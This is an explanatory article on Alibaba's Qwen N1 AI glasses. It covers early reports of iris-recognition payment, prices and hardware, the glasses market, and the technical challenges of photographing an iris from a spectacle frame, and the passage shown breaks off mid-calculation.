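# Alibaba's Qwen N1 AI glasses and payment by iris recognition

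## What was shown in Shanghai and what went on sale

On 10 September 2026, an unreleased pair of AI glasses from Qwen, the artificial intelligence unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, was on display at the Bund Summit, a finance and technology conference in Shanghai also called the Inclusion Conference on the Bund. AI glasses let the wearer use an AI assistant through built-in microphones, speakers and usually a camera; some also have a display. The pair was in the AI payment area, mostly hidden by black material. The exhibit suggested that the glasses would support payment by iris recognition, in which a camera confirms who is paying by reading the texture of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. Alibaba began selling the glasses on 13 October as the Qwen N1, in two versions, and only the more expensive one, the N1 Pro, reads the iris.

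### A covered pair of glasses

Reporters at the summit saw little more than a wrapped frame and its surroundings. The earliest account, *千问新款AI眼镜首次曝光，支持虹膜支付* (2026), appeared on the business news site Jiemian (界面) at 11:05 a.m. Its writer, Huang Xinyi of the STAR Market Daily, was at the stand and wrote that Qwen's new glasses had "apparently" turned up there, under so much black covering that nobody could yet judge the hardware or the other functions. Huang inferred from the content of the exhibition area that the new product "might" add iris recognition for the first time, which would match identities more precisely and so make payment by glasses safer and easier. The headline omits the "might" and presents iris payment as a supported feature.

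The other three reports that day largely repeated the first. 澎湃新闻's *千问新款AI眼镜首次曝光，或加入虹膜支付能力* (2026), from the Shanghai outlet known in English as The Paper, appeared 47 minutes later with almost the same sentences, but without the "apparently". 第一财经's *千问新款AI眼镜首次曝光，或加入虹膜支付能力* (2026) relayed The Paper's text at 13:17. In the evening, 新快报's *千问新款AI眼镜首次曝光，或成全球首个支持虹膜支付AI眼镜* (2026), from a newspaper in Guangdong, included the "apparently" again and repeated Huang's description nearly word for word. The outlets presumably copied one another or worked from the same handout, so it is safer to count the four reports as one observation.

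新快报 also claimed in its headline that these were possibly the first AI glasses in the world to support iris payment. That is wrong as a claim about the technology, because Ant International, the overseas arm of the payment business behind Alipay, had announced the same thing ten months earlier. Techgoondu's *Smart glasses can now scan your iris to pay for things* (2025) reported this on 14 November 2025. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Ant International’s iris authentication feature a world-first in smart glasses*, the company had worked with several glasses makers to add iris authentication to Alipay+ GlassPay, its payment system for smart glasses, and had tested it successfully on AlipayHK, the Hong Kong version of Alipay. Alibaba's glasses might still be the first that a shopper could buy with the feature working, but 新快报 offered no evidence for that either.

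新浪财经's *千问新款AI眼镜“保密式”展出，将加入虹膜支付能力* (2026), a news flash published at 12:44, gave more specific details, which Sina Tech, the technology desk of the Chinese portal Sina, had "learned", without saying from whom. It reported the name N1, an error rate below one in a million, tracking of the wearer's gaze towards the checkout device, and an identity check that requires only wearing the glasses. Visitors could not have confirmed any of these details by looking at a wrapped frame. The flash also quoted staff at the stand, who said the glasses have no display and thought they might therefore cost less than Qwen's existing S1. TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, repeated most of this and noted that Qwen had not yet disclosed full specifications, a price or a launch date.

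### Alibaba, Qwen, Ant Group and Alipay

An iris payment with these glasses involves two related but separate companies. Alibaba owns the shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall and a large cloud-computing business. It uses the name "Qwen" (千问 in Chinese) for a family of AI models, an assistant app launched in November 2025, and the business unit that sells both the app and the glasses. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) presents the app as a personal assistant connected to the company's other services and to Alipay.

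Alibaba set up a Qwen Consumer Business Group in December 2025 to make Qwen an app for all everyday tasks, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches second Qwen AI glasses S1* (2026). In March 2026 it placed Qwen, along with its model laboratory and three other units, in a new group called Alibaba Token Hub. Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Eddie Wu, would run that group directly.

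Ant Group, a digital payments company in Hangzhou, operates Alipay, the app that customers in Chinese shops use to pay by scanning a printed code or showing one on their phone. Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, which owns a third of it, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026), and takes a corresponding share of its profit. Qwen sells the glasses, Ant handles the payments, and the two developed the iris check together. Both gain if buyers trust the check, so neither is an independent source for figures on how well it works.

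### From the Quark glasses to the N1

Alibaba released its first glasses in November 2025 as Quark AI Glasses, named after its AI browser rather than Qwen. They came in two series, the S1 and the G1. The S1 had a display in front of each eye. According to Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, the G1 had the same core hardware but no displays. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Begins Selling Quark AI Glasses in China, Its First Qwen-Powered Wearables* attributed the G1's lower price to the missing display, so the stand staff in Shanghai had a precedent when they guessed the price of the new pair.

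Alibaba changed the brand name of its glasses from Quark to Qwen in early 2026. TechNode's *Qwen to unveil AI smart glasses at MWC 2026* (2026) cited an Alibaba employee as saying that the Quark and Qwen glasses shared the same algorithms and software and hardware teams, and that all later models would use the Qwen name. The company then presented the S1 and G1 under the new brand at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, reported that sales would start on 8 March. The G1 went on sale that day, and the S1 followed on 15 April. The N1 is a third Qwen model and, like the G1, has no display.

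Alibaba had announced the iris feature well before the Bund Summit. On 17 July, the first day of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Qwen said its glasses would become "agent glasses", whose assistant would carry out tasks through other software and services as well as answer questions. 紫牛新闻's *能监测体征、眼动追踪，灵活调用Skill和Agent，千问AI眼镜将升级为智能体眼镜* (2026), from the news service of a Nanjing newspaper, listed the new hardware technologies, which Qwen promised to add to its glasses before the end of the year. They included eye tracking, heart-rate and blood-oxygen sensors, and an iris identity check made with Ant Group. The partner and the purpose had therefore been public for eight weeks when the wrapped pair was shown on 10 September. Only the physical device on a payment stand was new, which was less than the headlines implied.

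LeiTech (2026), a Chinese technology outlet that covered the July conference, reported that the iris check was meant for payments and account operations. It also reported that the existing S1 and G1 glasses would receive the agent software as an update, but that functions that depend on the new sensors, such as eye tracking and health measurements, would require new hardware. Iris recognition surely belongs with them, since it too needs a camera pointed at the eye.

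Alibaba unveiled the glasses on 23 September at its Yunqi conference in Hangzhou. RFID世界网's *阿里千问新款AI眼镜N1系列今日亮相，支持4K录制，健康监测能力太强了* (2026), published that day, described two versions without displays, a standard N1 and an N1 Pro, and said the Pro had the eye-tracking module and iris payment. It said paying by iris was more private than paying by spoken command, because the wearer need not talk, and far safer, though it cited no test of the safety claim. 界面新闻's *千问新一代AI眼镜亮相，支持眼动追踪、虹膜支付* (2026), whose reporter tried the glasses at the stand, also attributed both functions to the N1 Pro. Customers could reserve a pair online immediately and buy one from 13 October.

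### The September reports against the product sold

Much of what Sina Tech had relayed matched what Alibaba announced, including the name, the lack of a display and the staff's guess about price. After subsidies and discounts, the N1 starts at 2,218 yuan and the N1 Pro at 2,600, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Qwen Deepens Personal Agent Push With New AI Glasses, Earbuds* (2026), compared with the 3,499 yuan that CnTechPost gave for the S1 in April. In the launch coverage, 紫牛新闻's *视频｜千问发布 AI 眼镜、AI 耳机三款 Personal Agent 全新硬件* (2026) repeated the error rate of less than one in a million and added that Qwen had developed the check with GPASS, Ant's framework for identity checks and payment on wearable devices. The repetition doesn't confirm the figure, which appeared in both September and October with no account of how anyone measured it.

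The glasses that Alibaba now sells as the N1 do not support iris payment, although early reports would lead a buyer to expect it. Sina Tech and TechNode attributed iris recognition to the N1 in September, which was reasonable because no one outside the company had yet mentioned a second version. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen N1 AI glasses with swappable batteries* (2026) reports that both versions take photographs and video and run the assistant, while the Pro adds eye-tracking controls, iris verification for payments and health monitoring. The covered pair was presumably a Pro or a prototype of one, though none of the September reporters could have told the difference.

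By launch day, at least one outlet had tried iris payment on a finished pair. 智东西's *阿里千问上新AI眼镜！实测用眼睛 “硬控”，2218元起* (2026) reports that iris payment and eye tracking felt fresh during a week with the N1 Pro, but also lists complaints such as lag in recording live photos. A week-long review can show that iris payment accepts the right person, but it can hardly show how often it would accept the wrong one.

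### Reading an eye: the basic terms

TechNode's September summary also conflated eye tracking with identity verification. It said eye tracking could let users look at a payment terminal to verify their identity. Sina Tech's Chinese text correctly lists the two as separate abilities.

Eye tracking estimates where a person is looking and doesn't require knowing who they are. Software finds the pupil in a stream of images and works out the direction of gaze from its position, updating the estimate many times a second. RFID世界网 reports that the N1 Pro's eye tracking is accurate to better than one degree in the centre of the field of view. At a reading distance of 40 centimetres, one degree is about seven millimetres, roughly a line of print on a menu, which fits the site's example of glasses that translate whichever line the wearer looks at.

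Iris recognition identifies people by the fine texture of ridges, furrows and spots in the iris. This texture stays the same, and it differs from person to person and even between one person's two eyes. When a user first registers, a camera photographs the iris and software converts its texture into a compact code called a template. Later, the camera takes a new picture, and the software computes a new code and scores how similar it is to the template. The two codes never match exactly, because the light, the angle and the position of the eyelid change between pictures. The system therefore uses a threshold score to decide whether they come from the same eye.

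A system can use such comparisons for verification or identification. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares their eye with the one template stored under that identity, as when someone unlocks a phone. In identification, the person makes no claim, and the system searches many stored templates to find out who they are, as a gate might do with a list of all the employees in a building. The Chinese launch reports use the term 虹膜核身, an iris check of identity, and LeiTech likewise wrote of verifying the wearer. A payment needs only verification if the glasses are already linked to one person's Alipay account.

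The distinction matters because the chance of a false match grows with the number of templates searched. Suppose a system wrongly accepts one in a thousand comparisons between different people. A stranger trying to pass as one particular user has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If the system instead searches 500 templates for a match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%, assuming the comparisons are independent. That makes the system useless for payment, even though the software and its error rate per comparison are the same. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to checking one user or searching many.

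The system can also make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. In a payment system, a false match would let a stranger spend the owner's money. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that the system wrongly rejects, in which case the owner may have to try again or pay by phone. A stricter match threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, and a looser one does the reverse, so a manufacturer can make either rate look excellent by letting the other get worse. The term in the Qwen reports, 误识率, normally refers to false matches. Neither Sina Tech nor 紫牛新闻 gave a rate for false non-matches.

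## Choosing a version: parts, battery, price and demand

The N1 Pro, the only version that reads the iris, costs 382 yuan (about $57) more than the N1 after subsidies and discounts, and its claimed battery life is an hour shorter. Both have the same camera, chips and replaceable battery. The table compares them with the models Alibaba released in November 2025.

| | N1 | N1 Pro | S1 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
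| Display | none | none | one for each eye | none |
| Camera | 50 megapixels, 4K video | same as N1 | 3K video, raised to 4K by software | same as S1 |
| Eye sensors | none | eye tracking and iris recognition | none | none |
| Health sensors | none | heart rate, blood oxygen, skin temperature | none | none |
| Claimed battery life | 9 hours | 8 hours | up to 24 hours with swappable batteries | no figure in the launch announcement |
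| List price (yuan) | 2,899 or 2,999 | 3,399 or 3,499 | 3,799 at launch, 3,499 in April 2026 | 1,899 at launch, apparently 2,899 by March 2026 |
| Lowest price after subsidy and discounts (yuan) | 2,218 | 2,600 | no separate figure | 1,997 |

All the battery figures come from Alibaba, and the S1's is not comparable with the others. In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud attributes the S1's 24 hours to a "swappable dual-battery system", so the figure presumably includes time on freshly charged spares. The nine-hour and eight-hour figures are for mixed use, but the launch reports don't describe the mix.

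### Two sets of list prices

*阿里千问N1系列AI眼镜发布* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), lists the N1 at 2,899 yuan and the Pro at 3,399. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils AI Glasses in Expanding Push into Gadgets* (2026) gives 2,999 and 3,499 yuan for the same models on the same day.

The Chinese reports agree on the discounted prices, which suggest that IT之家 is right about what the shops charged. The discounted prices of 2,218 and 2,600 yuan are both 76.5% of its list prices, 2,899 and 3,399 yuan. They are 74.0% and 74.3% of Bloomberg's list prices, which no single percentage reduction would produce. A 10% shop discount followed by a 15% subsidy leaves exactly 76.5% of the price, and 15% is the rate at which China's state scheme subsidises phones and similar devices. Bloomberg's prices are 100 yuan higher for both models, so they may be official prices from which the shops had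 already taken 100 yuan.

The government subsidy, which pays part of the price of certain consumer goods to encourage spending, covers AI glasses for the first time in 2026, according to *千问AI硬件：一副眼镜的「越界」，与一个Agent的野心* (2026), an analysis from the technology outlet Leiphone (雷峰网). A buyer who doesn't qualify for the subsidy would pay about 2,609 yuan for the N1 if the 10% discount still applied. That discount may not last, since 紫牛新闻 described the launch offers as limited-time. Both models come in a long-endurance kit, which adds 398 yuan to the list price and just under 230 yuan to the discounted price.

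The September guess that the N1 would cost less than the S1 also holds before subsidies. The N1's list price is 800 to 900 yuan below the S1's launch price and 500 to 600 yuan below the S1's April price. Before any reduction, the Pro is at most 100 yuan cheaper than the S1 was in April.

The G1 is cheaper still, though its list price is unclear. Alibaba Cloud gave a starting price of 1,899 yuan in November 2025. By March, Alizila was advertising the G1 from 1,997 yuan after subsidies, and CnTechPost's *Global AI glasses shipments surge as China market accelerates* (2026) gave the same figure alongside a list price of 2,899 yuan. It is unclear from the announcement whether Alibaba raised the list price by 1,000 yuan in under four months or the launch price already included discounts.

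### What a display costs, and what it gives

A display in glasses needs a tiny light source to form the picture, electronics to drive it, and optics that bring the picture to the eye without blocking the view. Many designs use a waveguide, a thin transparent plate that carries light sideways through the lens and releases it in front of the pupil. The S1 has two micro-OLED screens, whose pixels each give off their own light. These parts add cost and weight, and the screen draws power whenever it is on.

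The best available estimate of the saving comes from the S1 and the G1, which share their core hardware. At launch the S1 cost 1,900 yuan more than the G1, exactly half the S1's price. The parts surely cost less than that, since the difference may include a larger profit margin on the flagship. The N1 has no comparable pair, and its camera and third chip are also new.

Alibaba seems to have used some of the weight it saved for sensors. The G1 weighs 40 grams, and 雷峰网 gives 44 grams for the new glasses, in an article mainly about the Pro. If both figures were measured the same way, with or without lenses, the Pro weighs about four grams more than the G1, including its eye module and health sensors.

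Unlike the S1, the N1 can't show the wearer anything to read, such as directions or the text of a speech they are giving. It has to speak instead, which is slower for a long menu and awkward in a meeting or on a loud street. It also can't provide captions for someone who is hard of hearing. The Pro partly makes up for this with eye tracking, which lets it speak a translation of the line the wearer is looking at. But the wearer still can't read the amount of a payment in the glasses before approving it.

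The price advantage may not last. 第一财经's *中国智能眼镜市场分化，音频类下跌、AR类上涨，上游影响几何？* (2026) quoted an unnamed industry veteran as expecting glasses with simple green displays to reach the market in volume in the fourth quarter of 2026 at perhaps 1,500 to 1,800 yuan, well below the price of the subsidised N1. If the forecast is right, shoppers could reasonably question paying more for the N1, which has no screen, although a low price for display glasses doesn't show how good their camera or assistant would be.

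### Three chips and a small battery

The N1 and the Pro divide their work among three chips, according to 智东西. Qualcomm's Snapdragon AR1 handles photographs, video and heavy computation. The BES2800, from the Chinese company Bestechnic, handles Bluetooth, sound and routine tasks. The HX6538, from the Taiwanese company Himax, handles the low-power visual monitoring that lets the glasses detect when the wearer walks into a station. This monitoring has its own chip because it has to run all day, and a processor fast enough for 4K video would drain a small battery doing it.

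The Qualcomm chip in the glasses is more likely the AR1 than the AR1+, a separate, newer chip that some descriptions name. 智东西 specifies the first-generation AR1, and 雷峰网 also writes AR1. The confusion may come from parts lists such as RFID世界网's, which joins the three chips with plus signs and so puts a "+" directly after "AR1".

DoNews's *千问最新款AI硬件，走出一种“看眼色”路线* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report from the launch event, explains how the glasses monitor their surroundings. The low-power chip receives greyscale frames, which contain much less data than colour photographs, and uses them to roughly assess the surroundings. It doesn't take photographs or record video. If it detects something worth a closer look, the system wakes more powerful hardware in stages. In a meeting room, for example, the glasses combine images and sound before starting to take notes, if the wearer has switched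 that task on.

DoNews puts the power needed for this continuous watching at 5 milliwatts. The removable battery in the temple, the arm of the glasses, has a capacity of 272 milliampere-hours according to RFID世界网. Assuming 3.85 volts, a common rating for small lithium batteries, its energy is

0.272 Ah × 3.85 V ≈ 1.05 Wh,

while eight hours of watching uses

0.005 W × 8 h = 0.04 Wh,

or about 4% of the battery. The claim that the glasses can watch all day is therefore plausible, as far as the first stage goes. Each time the system wakes the larger chips it uses more, and DoNews doesn't report how often that happens or what it costs.

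IT之家 says both models have two batteries and that the wearer can replace the one in the temple. 智东西 reports that the Pro keeps working during the swap, even while being worn, so the other battery must be able to power it for at least that long. Neither report gives the other battery's capacity, so 1.05 Wh is a minimum for the total.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much power the Pro's extra sensors use. If the removable battery were the only one, the N1 would use an average of 116 milliwatts over nine hours and the Pro 131 milliwatts over eight, a difference of about 15 milliwatts. If the fixed battery were equally large, the difference would be about 29 milliwatts. In both cases, the eye and health modules use several times as much power as the all-day watching, assuming Alibaba tested both models with the same mix of tasks. That fits RFID世界网's explanation that the two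 modules reduce the Pro's battery life from nine hours to eight.

Heavy use would shorten these times greatly. If recording video took one watt, a full removable battery would last about an hour. 智东西 mentions a portable battery case with a capacity of 700 milliampere-hours. In theory, that is enough to refill the removable battery two and a half times, but the real figure would be somewhat lower because charging wastes energy.

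### Health sensors

The Pro measures heart rate and blood oxygen through a sensor in the nose pad. Such sensors shine light into the skin and record how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the small vessels, where it absorbs more light, so the signal rises and falls with the pulse. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs red and infrared light in different proportions from blood that doesn't, so comparing the two gives an estimate of blood oxygen. A separate sensor at the bridge of the nose measures skin temperature without touching the skin.

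RFID世界网 adds stress, heart-rate variability, neck strain and eye use to the list. Software estimates these from other signals, since stress, for instance, has no sensor of its own, and the estimates are less trustworthy than a pulse reading. 智东西 reports that the glasses generate calming music based on an estimate of the wearer's stress and mood, and a wrong estimate does little harm there.

Qwen makes a bolder promise, relayed by IT之家, that the glasses will interpret health data at the level of a chief physician, the senior grade of hospital doctor in China. Neither IT之家 nor 紫牛新闻 gives an error rate for any of the measurements, or a comparison with a clinical device or a doctor's judgement. 紫牛新闻 gives the example of a cyclist whom the glasses remind to adjust their breathing as their heart rate changes, but optical sensors are harder to use while cycling because sweat and movement disturb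 the contact between pad and skin. Yicai Global repeats the claim that these are the first AI glasses to monitor physical signs in real time, but being first doesn't show that the readings are accurate. A buyer can reasonably treat them like readings from a fitness band.

### What reviewers tried

智东西 published the fullest review. Its reporter, who presumably had the Pro on loan from Qwen, found it fairly comfortable, with the weight split evenly between front and back and no strong pull on the nose. The reporter also liked being able to assign blinks to actions such as taking a picture or skipping a song. Live photos, which are stills with a short moving clip attached, lag because the Pro starts the clip only after the wearer takes the picture, while a phone also keeps the moment before. This is a real weakness in a camera meant to catch things as the wearer sees them, though the reporter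 hoped a software update could improve it.

Much of the rest of that article describes what Qwen presented at the launch, including the camera's lens of one glass and five plastic elements and its three video stabilisation modes. The eight-hour battery life is also the official figure. A week was long enough to measure it, and the result would have been more useful to a buyer than details of the lens.

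The DoNews writer tried both models at the launch event and found them lighter than their thick temples suggested. The writer was more sceptical of the automatic sensing, arguing that the glasses can detect that the wearer is in a meeting room or a station, but not whether the people in the room are holding a meeting or chatting, or whether the wearer is in a hurry. The writer concluded that the system would be only an aid for now. This conclusion is based on a short trial, with no count of how often the sensing was wrong.

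Both articles appeared within two days of the launch, so they can describe how the glasses feel and which functions they have, but not how the battery ages, how often the hinge or removable battery fails, or whether wearers still use the glasses after a month.

### A market that is growing abroad and splitting in China

Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reports that 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 127% from a year earlier. Meta shipped 3.4 million of them, or 81.3%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026).

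Another research firm, Counterpoint, found growth of 263% over the same period (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). The firms evidently differ on what counts as AI glasses. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, reports Counterpoint's finding that 96% of the glasses had no display and that Meta made 94% of those. Meta also made 37% of the glasses with displays, which gives it about 92% of the whole market, well above Omdia's figure. On either count, all other makers, including Alibaba, together hold less than a fifth of the market.

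In China, by contrast, the research firm IDC counted 611,000 pairs of smart glasses and headsets shipped in the second quarter, 8.0% fewer than a year before and the first decline on record, according to 金融界's *IDC报告：2026年第二季度全球智能眼镜增长35.3%* (2026). But the N1's category, glasses with a camera but no display, grew 81.4% and made up 55.3% of the 332,000 audio and camera glasses shipped. Glasses with a see-through display more than doubled. If the 81.4% refers to units, shipments of audio glasses without a camera, an ageing product, must have fallen by 64%, from roughly 413,000 to 148,000, which would account for the overall decline.

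People in the industry told 第一财经 much the same. Yang Lei, marketing director of a company that makes glasses for other brands, said it had shipped up to 5,000 pairs of audio glasses a day at its peak between late 2024 and mid-2025, and had since moved nearly half its capacity to camera glasses. Chen Jun, an analyst at the research firm Sigmaintell, said buyers were replacing audio glasses with more capable ones.

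观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026) reports that 240,000 consumer AI and AR devices were sold in China in the third quarter, up 10% from a year earlier, after growth of 108% in the first quarter. The research firm CINNO attributed the slowdown to a pullback in display-free glasses, which made up 22% of the total, or about 53,000 pairs. Sales of all-in-one glasses with a display grew by 116%. CINNO's count is far smaller than IDC's and must cover fewer kinds of device, so the two can't be joined into one trend. Both show a shift towards displays, yet Alibaba launched a new display-free pair two weeks after the quarter ended. None of these counts includes the N1.

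Alibaba's share is uncertain. RFID世界网 cites "public data" that put Qwen first in China for AI glasses sales across all channels from January to May 2026, but does not say who collected them. IDC's report offers some support by listing Qwen among the leading brands of single-colour display glasses, a reference to the S1. Any lead is recent, since Xiaomi led in China and came second to Meta worldwide in the second half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Grew 139 Percent YoY in H2 2025*. Huawei, another domestic rival, has sold audio glasses since 2019.

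Bloomberg noted that the N1 was no cheaper than Meta's Ray-Ban glasses before discounts, and took this as a sign that Alibaba wanted to compete on quality and features. The N1's list price, reported by IT之家, is about $433, but Chinese buyers pay about $331 after the subsidy and discounts. That is below the average of about $376 that IDC (2026) expected for display-free glasses worldwide in 2026. IDC also expected the price of smart glasses to fall to about $229 by 2030.

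### Why Alibaba makes glasses, and whether people will wear them

Alibaba describes the glasses as a way to bring its assistant into daily life. At the launch, Song Gang, a vice president of the Qwen unit, said that AI wearables extend Qwen into the physical world and that the hardware should help the assistant act without waiting for instructions, Yicai Global reported. The company gave a similar reason for its first glasses in November 2025.

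雷峰网 also gives a commercial reason. Wearers can navigate with Alibaba's map service, book through its travel agency and pay with Alipay, and each of these gives the assistant more to work with. In the outlet's interpretation, Alibaba could sell the glasses at little or no profit and earn its money from the services, though it has not published its margin on the glasses. That strategy would explain why a company without a long history in eyewear included a payment check, because a wearer who can buy something by looking and nodding has one less reason to open another company's app.

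The plan depends on people wearing the glasses every day, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Li Hongwei, chief executive of the rival maker RayNeo, has said that the industry added more than 200 functions to AI glasses in 2025 but that fewer than 6% of users kept using them long term, according to 雷峰网. The figure is imprecise because 雷峰网 doesn't report how Li defined long-term use, but a seller of AI glasses has little reason to exaggerate how quickly customers lose interest. The DoNews writer suspects that the first buyers wanted the novelty, and that translation and photography, which phones already offer, won't persuade them to buy a second pair. IDC analyst Ye Qingqing also found that buyers remained cautious despite subsidies and promotions.

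Forecasts have been higher than shipments so far suggest. In March Omdia predicted shipments of more than 15 million AI glasses worldwide in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026). After 4.2 million in the first half, reaching that total would take almost 11 million in the second. For China, 雷峰网 cites a forecast of 4.51 million smart glasses for the year, up 78%, but four quarters like the second would give 2.4 million on IDC's count. Strong autumn sales, helped by the shopping festivals and the N1 itself, could narrow the gap, but closing it would take extraordinary sales.

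## Photographing the iris from inside a glasses frame

The N1 Pro has to photograph the iris with a camera in its own frame, a few centimetres from the eye and off to one side. This is harder than scanning an iris at a border, where the traveller stands still and looks straight into the scanner. Qwen and its supplier have published figures for how accurately the glasses track gaze, but the launch reports give none for the quality of the iris images. In the largest public test of similar cameras, the best software wrongly rejected about 5% of comparisons between images of the same iris when people held their gaze still, and about half when they looked around freely.

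### Taking and checking the picture

The launch reports mention only some of the steps, but most iris systems work in much the same way. A small lamp shines near-infrared light, which people can't see, on the eye. A camera takes a stream of pictures, and software finds the eye in each one. The software then traces where the iris meets the pupil and the white of the eye, and marks any eyelid, lash or reflection that covers it. Engineers call this segmentation. *Deep Neural Network and Data Augmentation Methodology for off-axis iris segmentation* (2019) points out that segmentation errors carry through to the later comparison. If the software mistakes a strip of eyelid for iris, for instance, the eyelid ends up in the template.

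The system then checks the picture's quality. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 6* (2015), requires ten measures for each picture, including sharpness, contrast and the roundness of the pupil. At least 70% of the iris must be visible. If a picture fails, the system should take another, and if time runs out, it keeps one failed picture as the best candidate. Keeping a failed picture makes sense in a registration office with a queue, but for a payment it would be safer to reject it and let the customer use a phone.

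*An Open-Source Framework for Quality-Assured Smartphone-Based Visible Light Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app with such a loop. The app scores every frame and either saves it or prompts the person to adjust their gaze, distance or eyelids, until it has eight good pictures of each eye. Getting a usable frame took less than 0.1 seconds on average for light eyes and about 0.2 seconds for dark ones. An open-source matching program, set so that false matches and false rejections were equally common, had a rate of 0.76% for each among 47 people. Similar programs had error rates of 7 to 12% on an older set of phone pictures taken without these checks. Some of the improvement must come from the setting, since the newer phone stood on a tripod and its flash lit the eye evenly.

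The picture taken at registration matters most because the system compares every later picture with it. MOSIP's *biometric specification*, which sets device rules for an open-source national identity platform, therefore requires the iris to be at least 210 pixels wide at registration and 150 at later checks.

Two pictures can also pass quality checks separately and still be hard to compare. If eyelids hide 30% of the iris in one and a different 30% in the other, the two share only 40% of the iris. The ISO/IEC standard therefore has separate measures for pairs, covering the shared visible area, pupil size and lighting. Pupil size matters because the iris stretches as the pupil shrinks and bunches up as the pupil widens. *A Siamese Network to Detect If Two Iris Images Are Monozygotic* (2025), a study of genetically identical irises, treats the ratio of pupil to iris as its most important quality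 measure for this reason. Someone who registers in dim light may therefore have more trouble paying in bright sunlight.

### Why the light is infrared

Melanin, the pigment that makes eyes brown, hides much of the iris texture in visible light but is nearly transparent in the near infrared. Between 70 and 90% of the world's population have dark brown eyes, according to *IREX IX Part Two Multispectral Iris Recognition* (Quinn, Grother and Matey, 2019). For this report, the US standards agency NIST tested iris recognition programs with pictures of more than 200 people. The program that did best in visible light wrongly rejected 4 to 6% of genuine comparisons under orange-red light, using both eyes, and fewer than 0.1% under infrared. In infrared, dark eyes tended to match better than light ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether dark irises are easier to recognise or developers had tuned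 their programs on them.

Infrared also reduces interference from surrounding light. A filter can block visible light, so the picture depends mainly on the glasses' own lamp. Modern LED room lights emit almost no near infrared, and reflections of lamps and screens on the eye largely disappear. But sunlight contains plenty of near infrared and can outshine a small lamp.

The exact wavelength also affects accuracy. For some programs in the NIST test, error rates differed by more than a factor of ten between 700 and 910 nanometres, and the best wavelength was probably around 850. A designer of outdoor glasses might prefer about 940, where water vapour in the air absorbs part of the sunlight. Nearly every program did worse at 970 than at 910, so using 940 could reduce accuracy somewhat. The launch reports don't give the N1 Pro's wavelength.

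### What the frame makes harder and easier

A camera directly in front of the eye would block the view, so it has to sit in the rim or near the nose and photograph the eye at an angle. From there the round iris looks like an ellipse. Its apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, to 71% at 45 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. The ellipse changes shape whenever the eye turns, because the viewing angle changes.

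A slip of the glasses matters more when the camera is close to the eye. If the camera is 25 millimetres away, a slip of 3 millimetres towards or away from the eye changes the distance by 12%, which alters the size of the iris in the picture and perhaps its focus. At 30 centimetres, the same slip would change the distance by 1%. MOSIP requires a capture distance of at least 10 centimetres, which no camera in a spectacle frame can provide. That rule is for separate scanners, though, and a camera designed for close range could fail it and still take good pictures.

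Eyelids and lashes cover more of the iris when the camera looks from above or below. For *Visible Iris Area as a Quality Metric for Reliable Iris Recognition* (2025), researchers took 3,341 pictures of 278 patients, many with the pupils dilated or while the patient squinted or opened their eyes wide. The software discarded 575 pictures (17.2%) because it couldn't find the iris properly or the resulting code was too poor. This rate would differ under other conditions, since the researchers raised it by deliberately including difficult eyes and lowered it by relaxing the software's limits on pupil size and covered iris.

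Spectacle lenses can reflect the infrared lamp back into the camera as bright spots, and a spot on the iris hides the texture behind it. Contact lenses with a printed pattern, such as coloured ones, are worse. ISO/IEC recommends that wearers avoid them and that software count the patterned area as covered. The glasses will probably reject someone who registers with bare eyes and later puts on coloured lenses.

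The frame also has advantages. The eye is always close and in roughly the same place, so the software doesn't have to search a whole scene for it, and a weak lamp is enough. The camera moves with the head and can keep taking pictures until it has a good one. With a phone, the user has to hold the device up at the right distance. Samsung put iris scanners in the Galaxy S8 and S9, but phone makers abandoned the idea over cost and usability, according to Venkataswamy and colleagues. Glasses solve part of the usability problem but still need the extra hardware.

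### The N1 Pro's eye camera

The eye-tracking system comes from JIIOV (极豪科技), a Chinese sensor company. The most detailed description is 定焦One's *千问新一代AI硬件发布，搭载极豪科技眼动交互方案* (2026), which reads like a supplier's announcement. It says the camera module measures less than 1.7 millimetres a side and that JIIOV designed the camera, infrared lamp and software together to fit the frame's limited space, power and computing capacity. It also says JIIOV keeps tuning the system for two of the problems above, lens reflections and shaking while the wearer walks, but it doesn't report how much the tuning helps.

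The same article repeats the gaze accuracy of within one degree at the centre of view and adds that tracking works from 0 to 100,000 lux, from a dark cinema to the midday sun. Both figures come from the makers. The upper limit does not show how much infrared the camera can tolerate, because lux measures only brightness as human eyes perceive it. A white LED lamp and the sun can both produce 100,000 lux, but only the sun would also expose the camera to strong near infrared. JIIOV's mention of midday outdoors suggests that it means sunlight, which a test report could confirm.

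Nor does accurate gaze prove that the pictures are good enough to recognise an iris. To estimate gaze, software mainly needs the centre of the pupil, which lies about 10 millimetres in front of the point around which the eye turns. A turn of one degree therefore moves it by

10 mm × π/180 ≈ 0.17 mm,

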